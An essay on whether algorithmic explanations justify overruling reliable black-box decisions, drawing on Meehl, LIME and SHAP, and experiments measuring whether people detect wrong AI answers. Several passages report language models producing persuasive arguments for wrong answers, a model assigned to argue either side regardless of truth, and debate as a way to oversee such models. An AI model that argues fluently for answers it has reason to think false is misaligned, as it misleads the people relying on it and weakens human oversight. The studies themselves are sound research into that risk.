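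The method also works for yes-or-no questions. Suppose A says that drivers can get from any town in a region to any other by road, and B says that they can't. B's witness is a list of some but not all of the towns, with no road connecting a town on the list to a town off it. Anyone with a complete list of the roads can check that there is no such road, and if there is none, B must be right.

In these cases *q* is zero, because no witness for a wrong answer can pass a correct check. Neither A's record nor B's makes any difference. This is a problem for Durán's definition, which requires a reliable algorithm. If B were right only half the time, a person who had checked the sums would still be justified in believing that the answer is 18. Durán could reply that the reliable algorithm here is the checker, or the person doing the sums.

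People still have to rely on the checker, and checkers can contain mistakes. One of the more complex algorithms in LEDA, a widely used algorithm library, pairs up the points of a network along its connections, making as many pairs as possible. The description of the algorithm and its implementation takes up 15 pages, while the checker fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove this checker correct, they found that it didn't test whether the pairs followed connections that were really in the network. A witness still helps because people have to examine only the short checker, which they can verify once and for all.

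Arguments about loans or medical treatment rarely come close to this standard, because they rely on generalisations that have exceptions and on judgements about what matters to the people involved.

### The same check can help a weak algorithm and harm a strong one

If an algorithm's reliability on a yes-or-no question is *r*, the odds that its answer is right are *r*/(1 − *r*) to 1. Evidence against the answer must therefore have a likelihood ratio greater than *r*/(1 − *r*) to make the opposite answer more probable. This threshold is 4 for an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The threshold for B's argument was only 24.75 because B's disagreement had already supplied a ratio of 4.

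The rule matters because, as the defenders of B's arguments point out, nobody has to choose between reliable algorithms and algorithms that come with arguments. The bank could add a second algorithm that produces arguments for A's answers, and have the employee examine them. Suppose the employee passes 90% of the arguments for right answers and 10% of the arguments for wrong ones, and reverses A's answer whenever the argument for it fails.

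If she does this with B, she keeps 720 of its 800 right answers and corrects 180 of its 200 wrong ones. That makes 900 right answers out of 1,000, which raises B's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If she does the same with A, she keeps 891 of its 990 right answers and corrects 9 of its 10 wrong ones, which lowers A's accuracy from 99% to 90%. An argument is nine times as likely to fail when the answer is wrong as when it is right, which is enough reason to overturn B's answers but not A's.

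### Susan and Dave

The defenders of B's arguments also claim that reliability can leave people without guidance. They imagine a patient, Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. Palliative care would therefore suit him better. His physician, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, because most people would accept these side effects for a longer life. She then consults a black-box algorithm, which recommends palliative care.

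Susan knows that the algorithm is more reliable than she is. She rechecks her reasoning and finds no mistake, but she has overlooked how much Dave cares about food, even though she typed his background into the notes herself. If her reasoning were faultless, the algorithm would have to be mistaken, but if she has made a mistake, the algorithm is much more likely to be right. She can't tell which is the case, so the defenders of B's arguments conclude that she has no reason to think she, rather than the algorithm, is mistaken.

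This underestimates the evidence that the algorithm's record gives her. Suppose Susan is right 70% of the time about such treatments, the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 patients with two possible treatments, they would disagree on 34. The algorithm would be right in 27 of these cases and Susan in 7, so the algorithm would be right in 79% of their disagreements. She therefore has good reason to think that the mistake is hers, even though she cannot find it.

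If she looks for a mistake and finds none, she should be somewhat more confident in her own view. But if she finds half of her mistakes, she would miss 13.5 of the 27, and the algorithm would be right in 66% of the remaining disagreements. She would have to find about three-quarters of her mistakes to be as likely as the algorithm to be right.

Elga's account of disagreement supports this way of thinking. He holds that when an adviser disagrees with you, you should ask how likely you would have thought it, before working through the question, that you would be right in a disagreement with these circumstances. If you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 each while she gets $280, you can trust your own answer, because an absurd result is usually a mistake. But you cannot favour your own answer just because your reasoning still convinces you. Someone who did this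 in every disagreement would come to believe that she was the better judge without ever checking who had been right.

If Susan overruled the algorithm whenever she could not find her own mistake, she would also lose much of the benefit of using it. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, and that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with what they believe. If Susan followed the algorithm only when it agreed with her, she would still be right 70% of the time, because all of the improvement to 90% comes from cases in which she changes her mind.

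Still, Susan cannot tell from the 79% figure whether Dave's case is among the 21% in which she is right, or what she might have overlooked. If an argument mentioned Dave's love of food, she could ask him about it. If he confirmed that he would rather have a shorter life in which he could enjoy eating, she would understand why palliative care was better for him. If he said he would give up that pleasure for more time with his family, the argument would fail. Since the odds that the algorithm is right are only 27 to 7, evidence for chemotherapy with a likelihood ratio of about 4 would be enough to make it the better choice, and a clear statement of what Dave wants could easily be that strong.

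Even without an argument from an algorithm, Susan could have asked Dave what mattered to him, and perhaps a good physician would have. The disagreement itself gives her a reason to ask. But a patient's notes contain many facts, and she would learn from the argument which one to ask about.

When physician and algorithm are about equally reliable, neither answer starts out more likely to be right, so a modest reason such as the patient's history can decide between them. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a system called PE-TER that recommends treatments for blood clots in the lungs and performs about as well as human clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small clot and a history of bleeding, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without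 treatment. The patient is stable and worried about blood thinners because of earlier bad experiences.

Pozzi and colleagues add that both sides may be wrong, or both partly right. For example, Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor PE-TER had suggested at first. The calculations for A and B exclude this possibility because they concern a yes-or-no question, where any evidence that A is wrong is equally good evidence that B is right. With several possible treatments, an argument that refutes A's recommendation may not support B's.

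## Do explanations help people notice when an algorithm is wrong?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a case where anyone would overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, and such predictions are usually right. But an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, because hardly anyone in its data had one, so the observer should expect the man to stay at home.

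The broken leg is an ideal defeater. The observer can see the plaster cast, so she is probably right that the leg is broken, and she needs no statistics to know that this matters more than the man's fondness for films. Defenders of arguments like B's hope that a second algorithm will reveal such facts. However, the second algorithm produces an argument for every answer B gives, including the 20% that are wrong. Its arguments are useful in practice only if people reject the bad ones far more often than the good ones.

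### Experts who overrule formulas

Meehl collected studies that compared the predictions of psychologists and other clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he concluded early on that the research strongly favoured the formulas. He was therefore not recommending that experts overrule formulas freely.

Later research mostly supported Meehl. In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl says that no more than 5% of these studies favoured the clinicians. But Grove and colleagues reported that clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16% of them, depending on the analysis, and formulas in 33% to 47%.

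These figures compare experts working alone with formulas working alone. An expert who sees the formula's answer and may overrule it could in principle beat both, by following the formula except when she spots something it doesn't account for, such as a broken leg. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of cases, inexperienced clinicians in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. Seeing the rule's results raised the inexperienced clinicians' accuracy to 68% and the experienced clinicians' to 75%, but both groups would have done better to follow the rule every time.

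When a rule is right 83% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are nearly 5 to 1, and a clinician needs evidence stronger than that to justify an exception. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians make too many exceptions and wrongly change more of a formula's answers than they correct. They thought clinicians who overruled formulas more sparingly might gain an advantage, but nobody had tested this properly. Drawing on this research, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout argued in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) that people abandon reliable rules too often because they are overconfident about their ability to recognise exceptions.

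People can also make the opposite mistake and trust an algorithm when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

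The clinicians trusted the rule too little, and the radiologists trusted the suggestions too much. Telling people to trust an algorithm more, or to trust it less, reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. An explanation can reduce both, but only if it helps people tell the algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Arguments for one answer

Experiments can test this by measuring how often people accept an algorithm's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates equally, it has made people more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, which must exceed 24.75 for B's argument to justify switching from A's answer to B's. If only B is available, people can improve on it by reversing the answers whose arguments they reject,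 but only if they reject wrong answers more than 4 times as often as right ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested arguments very similar to those that accompany B's answers. They gave eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges to people who had finished high school. These people knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write its own, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

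One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. They accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Another group also read an argument for each answer, which a second language model had written afterwards. They accepted 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That is slightly harsh, since acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged only about a hundred answers of each kind, so chance could account for much of the difference. People who read the arguments were only 1.3 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the bank's employee did no better and switched from A's answer to B's whenever she accepted B's argument, the bank would be right 88% of the time, compared with 99% if it ignored B.

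In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Explanations raised the share who agreed with the language model from 67% to 78% when it was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. Participants were more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, with or without an explanation, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The wrong answer was therefore often the one that people already found plausible.

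Explanations also made the participants less curious. When the model was wrong, 65% of them wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one. An explanation for a wrong answer can therefore do harm by discouraging questions that might have exposed the mistake.

More capable models do not seem to make errors easier to notice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue with people about science and technology that few of them knew much about. They assigned the model one of two statements to defend, regardless of which was true, and people could question it before deciding which statement was true. People's accuracy went from 51% before the debate to 49% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. If the model defended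 the true statement half the time, people accepted its statement about as often when it was false as when it was true. The likelihood ratio was then about 1, so persuading someone was no evidence that the model was right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares human persuaders with language models and reports that the advantage of arguing for a true claim was clearest for the humans. The humans did worst when they argued for false claims that they believed to be false. Perhaps listeners can tell when a person doesn't believe what she is saying, whereas a language model writes just as fluently for either side.

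### When people know that the algorithm is usually right

In many of these experiments the algorithm was wrong half the time, which is much worse than A or B. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a chatbot was usually but not always right, and asked each person four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants could discuss each question with it for as long as they liked.

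The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had simply accepted the model's original answers. They correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, so they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on the model, they needed to be more than three times as likely, because it gave three right answers for every wrong one.

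Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected mistakes. In 20 of them, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, which someone reading a single finished argument can't do.

People can also become more accurate overall without getting better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. If the algorithm is usually right, they will score better just by accepting more of its answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably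 between right and wrong advice, so these gains are not evidence that explanations helped people recognise errors.

### Earlier experiments

Experiments with older kinds of algorithms had similar results. As Palod and colleagues report, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw explanations agreed with an algorithm more often, whether or not it was right.

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. An ordinary algorithm raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-rays had influenced its output. The researchers also built deliberately biased algorithms, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and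 by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but this was not enough to make the clinicians suspicious of the algorithms.

A more recent review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently stop clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations and sometimes increase trust in them. Clinicians also defer more as outputs become harder to check independently.

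Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an algorithm did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination usually did worse than the algorithm alone when the algorithm was better than the people, but usually beat both when the people were better. This is roughly what we would expect from the calculations for A and B.

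### Tasks in which explanations helped

Explanations have sometimes helped people detect mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. The 20 people who saw only its answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Another 20, who also read its explanations, accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers and 60% for ChatGPT-5 itself.

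These readers corrected wrong answers 4.4 times as often as they rejected right ones, just above the threshold of 4. At the same rates, they would raise algorithm B's accuracy from 80% to about 81% but lower algorithm A's from 99% to about 89%.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the algorithm's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though it did not improve their accuracy. In a second experiment, people who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16% of its mistakes.

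The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. She can compare each step with the text, whereas a description of a visual pattern still leaves her to find the pattern in the shapes. This can't fully account for the difference, because explanations written by human experts were much less helpful on the same LSAT questions. People who read those accepted 68% of the right answers and corrected 36% of the wrong ones. Each group was also small, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

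Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in the same year that explanations could make people rely less on wrong answers about how to get out of a maze, if the explanations made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A path drawn through a maze resembles the witnesses that certifying algorithms produce, because anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall.

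Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this idea. When the model gave links to sources instead of an explanation, agreement with its wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, and agreement with its right answers rose from 67% to 73%. Sources helped even though people opened them less than a third of the time. People also did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction.

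A reader may notice a contradiction or a faulty inference in an explanation, but nothing in the text shows what it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning from language models and found a low detection rate for omissions, perhaps because people fill in missing steps as they read. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. This is a problem for defenders of B's arguments, because an argument that Steve will default could be accurate in every detail without mentioning that his parents have guaranteed the loan.

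### Hearing the other side

An argument for the opposite answer can give people considerations they would otherwise miss. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a third group read arguments both for and against the model's answer. They accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Unlike the group that read only supporting arguments, they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no argument.

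Recchia and colleagues showed half of their participants arguments for both answers before the conversation with the chatbot. These participants were right more often than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, their stated probabilities were further from the truth than the others'.

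Debate takes this further by having two copies of a model argue against each other over several rounds. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, whereas questioning a single advocate did not improve it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in studies from 2023 and 2024 were also more accurate with a debate than with a single advocate who was wrong half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes with a single advocate arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. They switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of cases after hearing a single advocate, and in 8.6% after a debate.

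Debate still falls far short of the thresholds. An accuracy of 58% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, a ratio of 3, but only 28% of the judgements were that confident. Replacing the human judge with a language model may not solve the problem either. When Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, judged the statements, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a single advocate.

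### How the results compare with the thresholds

The table shows the ratios for the experiments with separate results for right and wrong answers. The ratios reflect everything the participants had to go on, including their own knowledge, not just the explanation. Some people in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues rejected a wrong answer but chose another wrong one, so the figures for those experiments are limits.

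| Experiment and what people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance ratio (24.75 needed to overturn A) | Rejection ratio (4 needed to improve on B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, answer only | 67% | 78% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Same experiment, answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Same experiment, answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 61% | 53% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
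| Same experiment, argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Same experiment, arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 82% | 63% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles with explanation | 84% | at most 84% | at least 1.0 | at least 1.0 |
| Same authors, LSAT with answer only | 63% | at most 73% | at least 0.9 | at least 0.7 |
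| Same authors, LSAT with explanation | 89% | at most 53% | at least 1.7 | at least 4.4 |

None of these groups is known to have come close to 24.75. Evidence below that threshold can still have some force, but very little here. If B's argument convinced someone as discerning as the people who read one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the probability that A is right would fall only from 96.1% to about 95%.

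### Is poor detection a separate question?

Defenders of B's arguments accept that people may believe bogus arguments. They reply that an argument has justificatory force if it presents a genuine reason, whether or not people can recognise genuine reasons.

They are right that a fact can support a conclusion even if nobody believes the person who reports it, as the man's broken leg makes it unlikely that he will go to the cinema. But the thought experiment is about which answer someone should accept, and she has to decide from what she can tell about the argument. If she finds bad arguments as convincing as good ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is good. So even when B is right and has given her a genuine reason, she may not be justified in rejecting A's answer.

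The defenders' reply also depends on people being able to detect errors, so the evidence about error detection bears directly on it. They say that post-hoc arguments have force when a person identifies the reasons in them as genuine, and they expect users to know when to reject an output by finding errors in the argument for it.

They add that people are even worse at producing sound arguments than at finding errors in other people's, and they compare the second algorithm to peer review. They may well be right, but this only shows that people do better with an algorithm's arguments than without them. On the reliability view, people should instead accept the more reliable algorithm's answer. Recchia and colleagues' participants did much better with the chatbot than alone, but still worse than if they had accepted all its original answers.

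Their other reply is more promising. If the algorithm that comes with arguments is also more reliable, it will produce fewer bogus arguments for people to fall for. But as the thresholds show, its users will also need to be better at finding mistakes in order to improve on its decisions.

The experiments also don't rule out that arguments help when people can check them. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve or look up, so the participants had to judge how plausible each argument sounded. If B's argument is that Steve's employer closed last week, the bank can telephone the employer to check. The employee's skill at judging arguments then matters much less than the result of the call. She no longer has to take the closure on trust, though she still has to judge how much it affects Steve's chances of repaying.

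People are most likely to improve on an algorithm when they know something relevant that it does not take into account. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants did well simply by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest.

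## Must an explanation show how the algorithm reached its answer?

People who think that explanations add justification disagree about what an explanation should contain. Suppose the bank's algorithm classified Steve as "will default" because of his postcode, and a second algorithm then generated an argument for that classification based on the fact that borrowers with debts like his seldom repay. Some philosophers would say that the bank still has no proper explanation, because Steve's debts did not affect the output. Others would say that the explanation is adequate, because his debts are a good reason to refuse the loan.

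### How LIME and SHAP work

Researchers designed LIME and a similar program, SHAP, to show what led to an output. LIME does this by running the black box on cases similar to the one being explained.

Suppose the bank's black box takes in an applicant's income and debts, both in thousands of dollars. It squares the income, divides by 100 and subtracts the debts, and it approves the loan if the result is zero or more. (A real black box would have many more inputs and no formula this short. Nobody at the bank knows the formula.) Steve earns 40 and owes 20, so he scores 16 − 20 = −4 and the bank refuses him. LIME then takes these steps:

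1. It makes up many applicants who differ a little from Steve, such as one who earns 41 and owes 20.
2. It runs the black box on each of them. The applicant who earns 41 scores −3.19. One who earns 39 and owes 20 scores −4.79, and one who earns 40 and owes 19 scores −3.
3. It gives each made-up applicant a weight, which is larger the more the applicant resembles Steve.
4. It searches for a simple formula that reproduces these scores as closely as possible, especially for the applicants with large weights.

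In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box, *z* is a made-up applicant, *π*(*z*) is that applicant's weight, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of the formula.

For Steve, the result is very close to 0.8 × income − debts − 16. This formula also gives him −4 and reaches zero at an income of 45, so the bank can tell him that he would have got the loan if he had earned $45,000. That is nearly right, since the black box's real cut-off for someone with his debts is about $44,700.

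Steve's formula fails for people unlike him. Stacey earns 80 and owes 55, so the black box gives her 64 − 55 = 9 and the bank lends to her. Steve's formula would give her 64 − 55 − 16 = −7, which means a refusal. Because the black box squares income, an extra $1,000 adds about 0.8 to the score at Steve's income and about 1.6 at Stacey's. A formula with one fixed weight for income can't match both.

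SHAP divides an output among the inputs, using a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing the gains of a joint project among its contributors. Suppose a different black box gives a typical applicant a 90% chance of repaying and gives Steve 40%. SHAP divides the 50 points between his income and his debts. If the typical applicant had Steve's income, the figure would fall to 80%, and adding Steve's debts would then bring it to 40%. In that order, income accounts for 10 points and debts for 40. If the debts are added first, they lower the figure to 70% and his income then lowers it to 40%, so debts account for 20 points and income for 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 20 points for income and 30 for debts. In practice, it compares Steve's prediction with the average for many applicants, and it estimates the result when there are too many orders to try.

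These numbers add up correctly, but Steve could easily misread them. If he reduced his debts to a typical level, the black box would give him 80%, a gain of 40 points, not 30.

### Babic and Cohen's criticism

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that people who ask for the reasons behind a decision get something else from programs that generate explanations. They object that these explanations are neither unique nor sincere.

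Different applicants get different formulas, and even one applicant could get several. Steve's formula depends on how closely the made-up applicants resemble him, which someone has to decide because there is no mathematical rule for choosing. If LIME spread their incomes evenly between 20 and 60 and weighted them equally, his formula would be about 0.8 × income − debts − 14.7. The bank would then tell him that he needed to earn about $43,300, but if he came back with exactly that income, the black box would refuse him again.

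Babic and Cohen give a similar example of an imaginary law school whose neural network selects students by college grades and admission test scores. A straight line matches the network's decisions well for average applicants. But an applicant with a very high test score who relied on that line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. The school could draw a separate line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen think this makes things worse. If two rejected applicants compared their explanations, each might find that she would have got in under the rule the school gave the other.

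To explain what they mean by insincerity, they imagine a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge has denied him parole. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks through that morning's decisions for a pattern. He notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and he tells the prisoner that this was the reason. The clerk could just as well have noticed that they had all volunteered for a city clean-up, or that they were all wearing blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen think LIME and SHAP are like this clerk. (They don't mean that a program intends to deceive anyone.)

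The comparison understates what LIME can do. The clerk has only the judge's past decisions and can't ask her what she would have decided if the prisoner had earned a diploma. LIME can run the black box on an applicant who is just like Steve but earns more. If the score rises, that is evidence that income affected it. So Steve's first formula is roughly true of small changes to his own case, but it is misleading when the bank presents it as the rule it applies to everyone.

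Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to need no second program to explain them, though these can be less accurate. In their law school example, a simple formula misclassifies 9 of 150 students and a neural network misclassifies 6. They tentatively suggest that the law should require simple models when democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake, though they don't think it should always do so.

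### A defence of approximate explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that programs like LIME only approximate the black box, but argues that an approximation can still be useful. Doctors' explanations, too, often fail to match the process that led to their judgements, yet people rely on them. Scientists also learn a great deal from models that simplify the world.

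An approximation can help people predict what the black box will do. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's outputs would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this understands something about what drives the outputs, even if she cannot describe any step of the calculation.

Explanations may also make decisions more accurate. Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heatmaps than when they saw only the black box's predictions. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. By contrast, heatmaps did little to protect the hospital clinicians in the JAMA study from biased algorithms. Perhaps radiologists are better at judging whether a highlighted patch looks like disease.

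The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such explanations must be wrong, since an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Her argument holds for an explanation meant to cover every case. But Steve's formula only has to be accurate for applicants like him, even if it is useless for everyone else.

A more serious worry is that people may not notice when an explanation is worthless. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which explanation programs produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. They accept that such explanations cannot justify an output by themselves, and want clinicians to combine them with information about who built the system, how its makers tried to avoid bias, and how reliable it is.

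### Should people compare the algorithm's reasons with good ones?

Some philosophers want a second algorithm to present the considerations behind an output as if they were a person's motives. They call this reason-giving explainable AI. The user compares these considerations with the normative reasons and accepts the output if they match.

In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system that ranks a Black woman called April last among the applicants for a job. If Herbert learns that the ranking depended on her race or sex, he knows he should not rely on it, and April can rightly blame him if he does. If he cannot find out, blaming him would be unfair. Blaming the system's developers may be unfair too, because they may not have been able to foresee the problem.

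Babic and Cohen give another argument for wanting the real reasons. Suppose two navy pilots fly one behind the other, and the one in front slows down because of thick cloud but tells the other it was because the gap between them had grown too large. That would have been a good reason, but if the second pilot believes him, they may crash the next time they meet thick cloud.

Defenders of B's arguments reply that even very good algorithms rarely use the correct-making features and instead use proxies, facts that tend to go along with those features. The algorithm that rightly recommended palliative care for Dave may have relied partly on his ethnicity, and he would choose the wrong treatment if he rejected the recommendation for that reason.

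An algorithm can rely on something irrelevant and still be right, but it can be useful to know which proxy it relied on. Suppose postcodes help to predict default because many people in Steve's area have insecure jobs. If Steve has a permanent job, an employee who knows that the output depended on his postcode has found a possible defeater, which an argument about his debts would not have revealed.

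### The appeal judge

Defenders of B's arguments think it is enough for people to have good normative reasons, whatever led the algorithm to its output. Babic and colleagues defend a similar view by comparison with an appeal judge, who reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and ignores her motives. They add that different lines of legal reasoning can support the same ruling, and that the trial judge may not know her own motives.

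The two groups disagree about where the reasons should come from. The defenders of B's arguments want a second algorithm to produce them. Babic and colleagues think people should generally supply them, because justifying a decision often means choosing between competing values, which facts alone cannot settle. They also say people can trust a model they do not understand if it is both reliable and justifiable, so they don't regard good reasons as a substitute for reliability.

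Three years earlier, Babic and Cohen had drawn a different lesson from appeals. They thought courts make do with a judge's stated reasons because nobody can require her to know her real ones, and that appeals would work much better if she knew them. They argued that designers of algorithms have no such excuse, because they can often build a model simple enough for anyone to follow. The later article is mainly about models that simple ones can't replace, so the two positions are partly compatible. But the later article also says that explanations of an algorithm's workings are not even desirable, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument about the pilots.

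American courts sometimes ask about motives. Under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor who appears to have excluded jurors because of their race must give another reason, and the trial judge must decide whether it is the real one. For example, the judge can check whether the prosecutor accepted white jurors to whom the same reason applied.

### The Bank Loan case

The defenders of B's arguments test their view on a similar case, which they call Bank Loan. The black box turns down a loan application from Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680. The second algorithm's justification is that his score is below 720 and his income is within a certain range. But the black box typically rejects white applicants in a similar position only if their score is 660. A bank could reasonably adopt either standard, depending on how much risk it would accept. The banker sees one application at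 a time and does not remember the justifications for the others, so she agrees with every refusal.

The defenders accept that this is unfair to Sam. They say the bank should regularly audit the justifications for consistency. An auditor would see that the bank had refused Sam because his score was below 720 but had lent to white applicants with the same score.

The defenders don't think the auditor needs to look inside the algorithm. Past injustice has affected people's income, wealth and savings, so race is correlated with how likely they are to repay. An accurate algorithm will therefore probably make some use of race, or of something like an address that stands in for it. The defenders think this can be unjust without making the procedure unfair. In their view, procedural fairness depends on whether the banker acts on the same reasons in similar cases.

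They apply this to a bank whose second algorithm always cites a minimum score of 700, while the black box actually requires 710 from Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant has a score between 700 and 710, they consider the bank's procedure fair. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied, the banker would notice that the justification did not fit his score and could approve the loan.

An audit would work in Bank Loan because the second algorithm states the two thresholds. It might not work if the justifications varied more. Suppose the bank refuses Sam, citing his score and the fact that he has been in his job for only two years. It lends to a white applicant with the same score who has been in her job for one year, citing her savings. An auditor could not call these reasons inconsistent, since a bank may reasonably care a lot about savings. Applicants differ in so many ways that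 a capable second algorithm could find a reasonable-sounding difference between almost any two of them. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to look past the justifications and compare how often the bank lends to Black and white applicants with similar finances.

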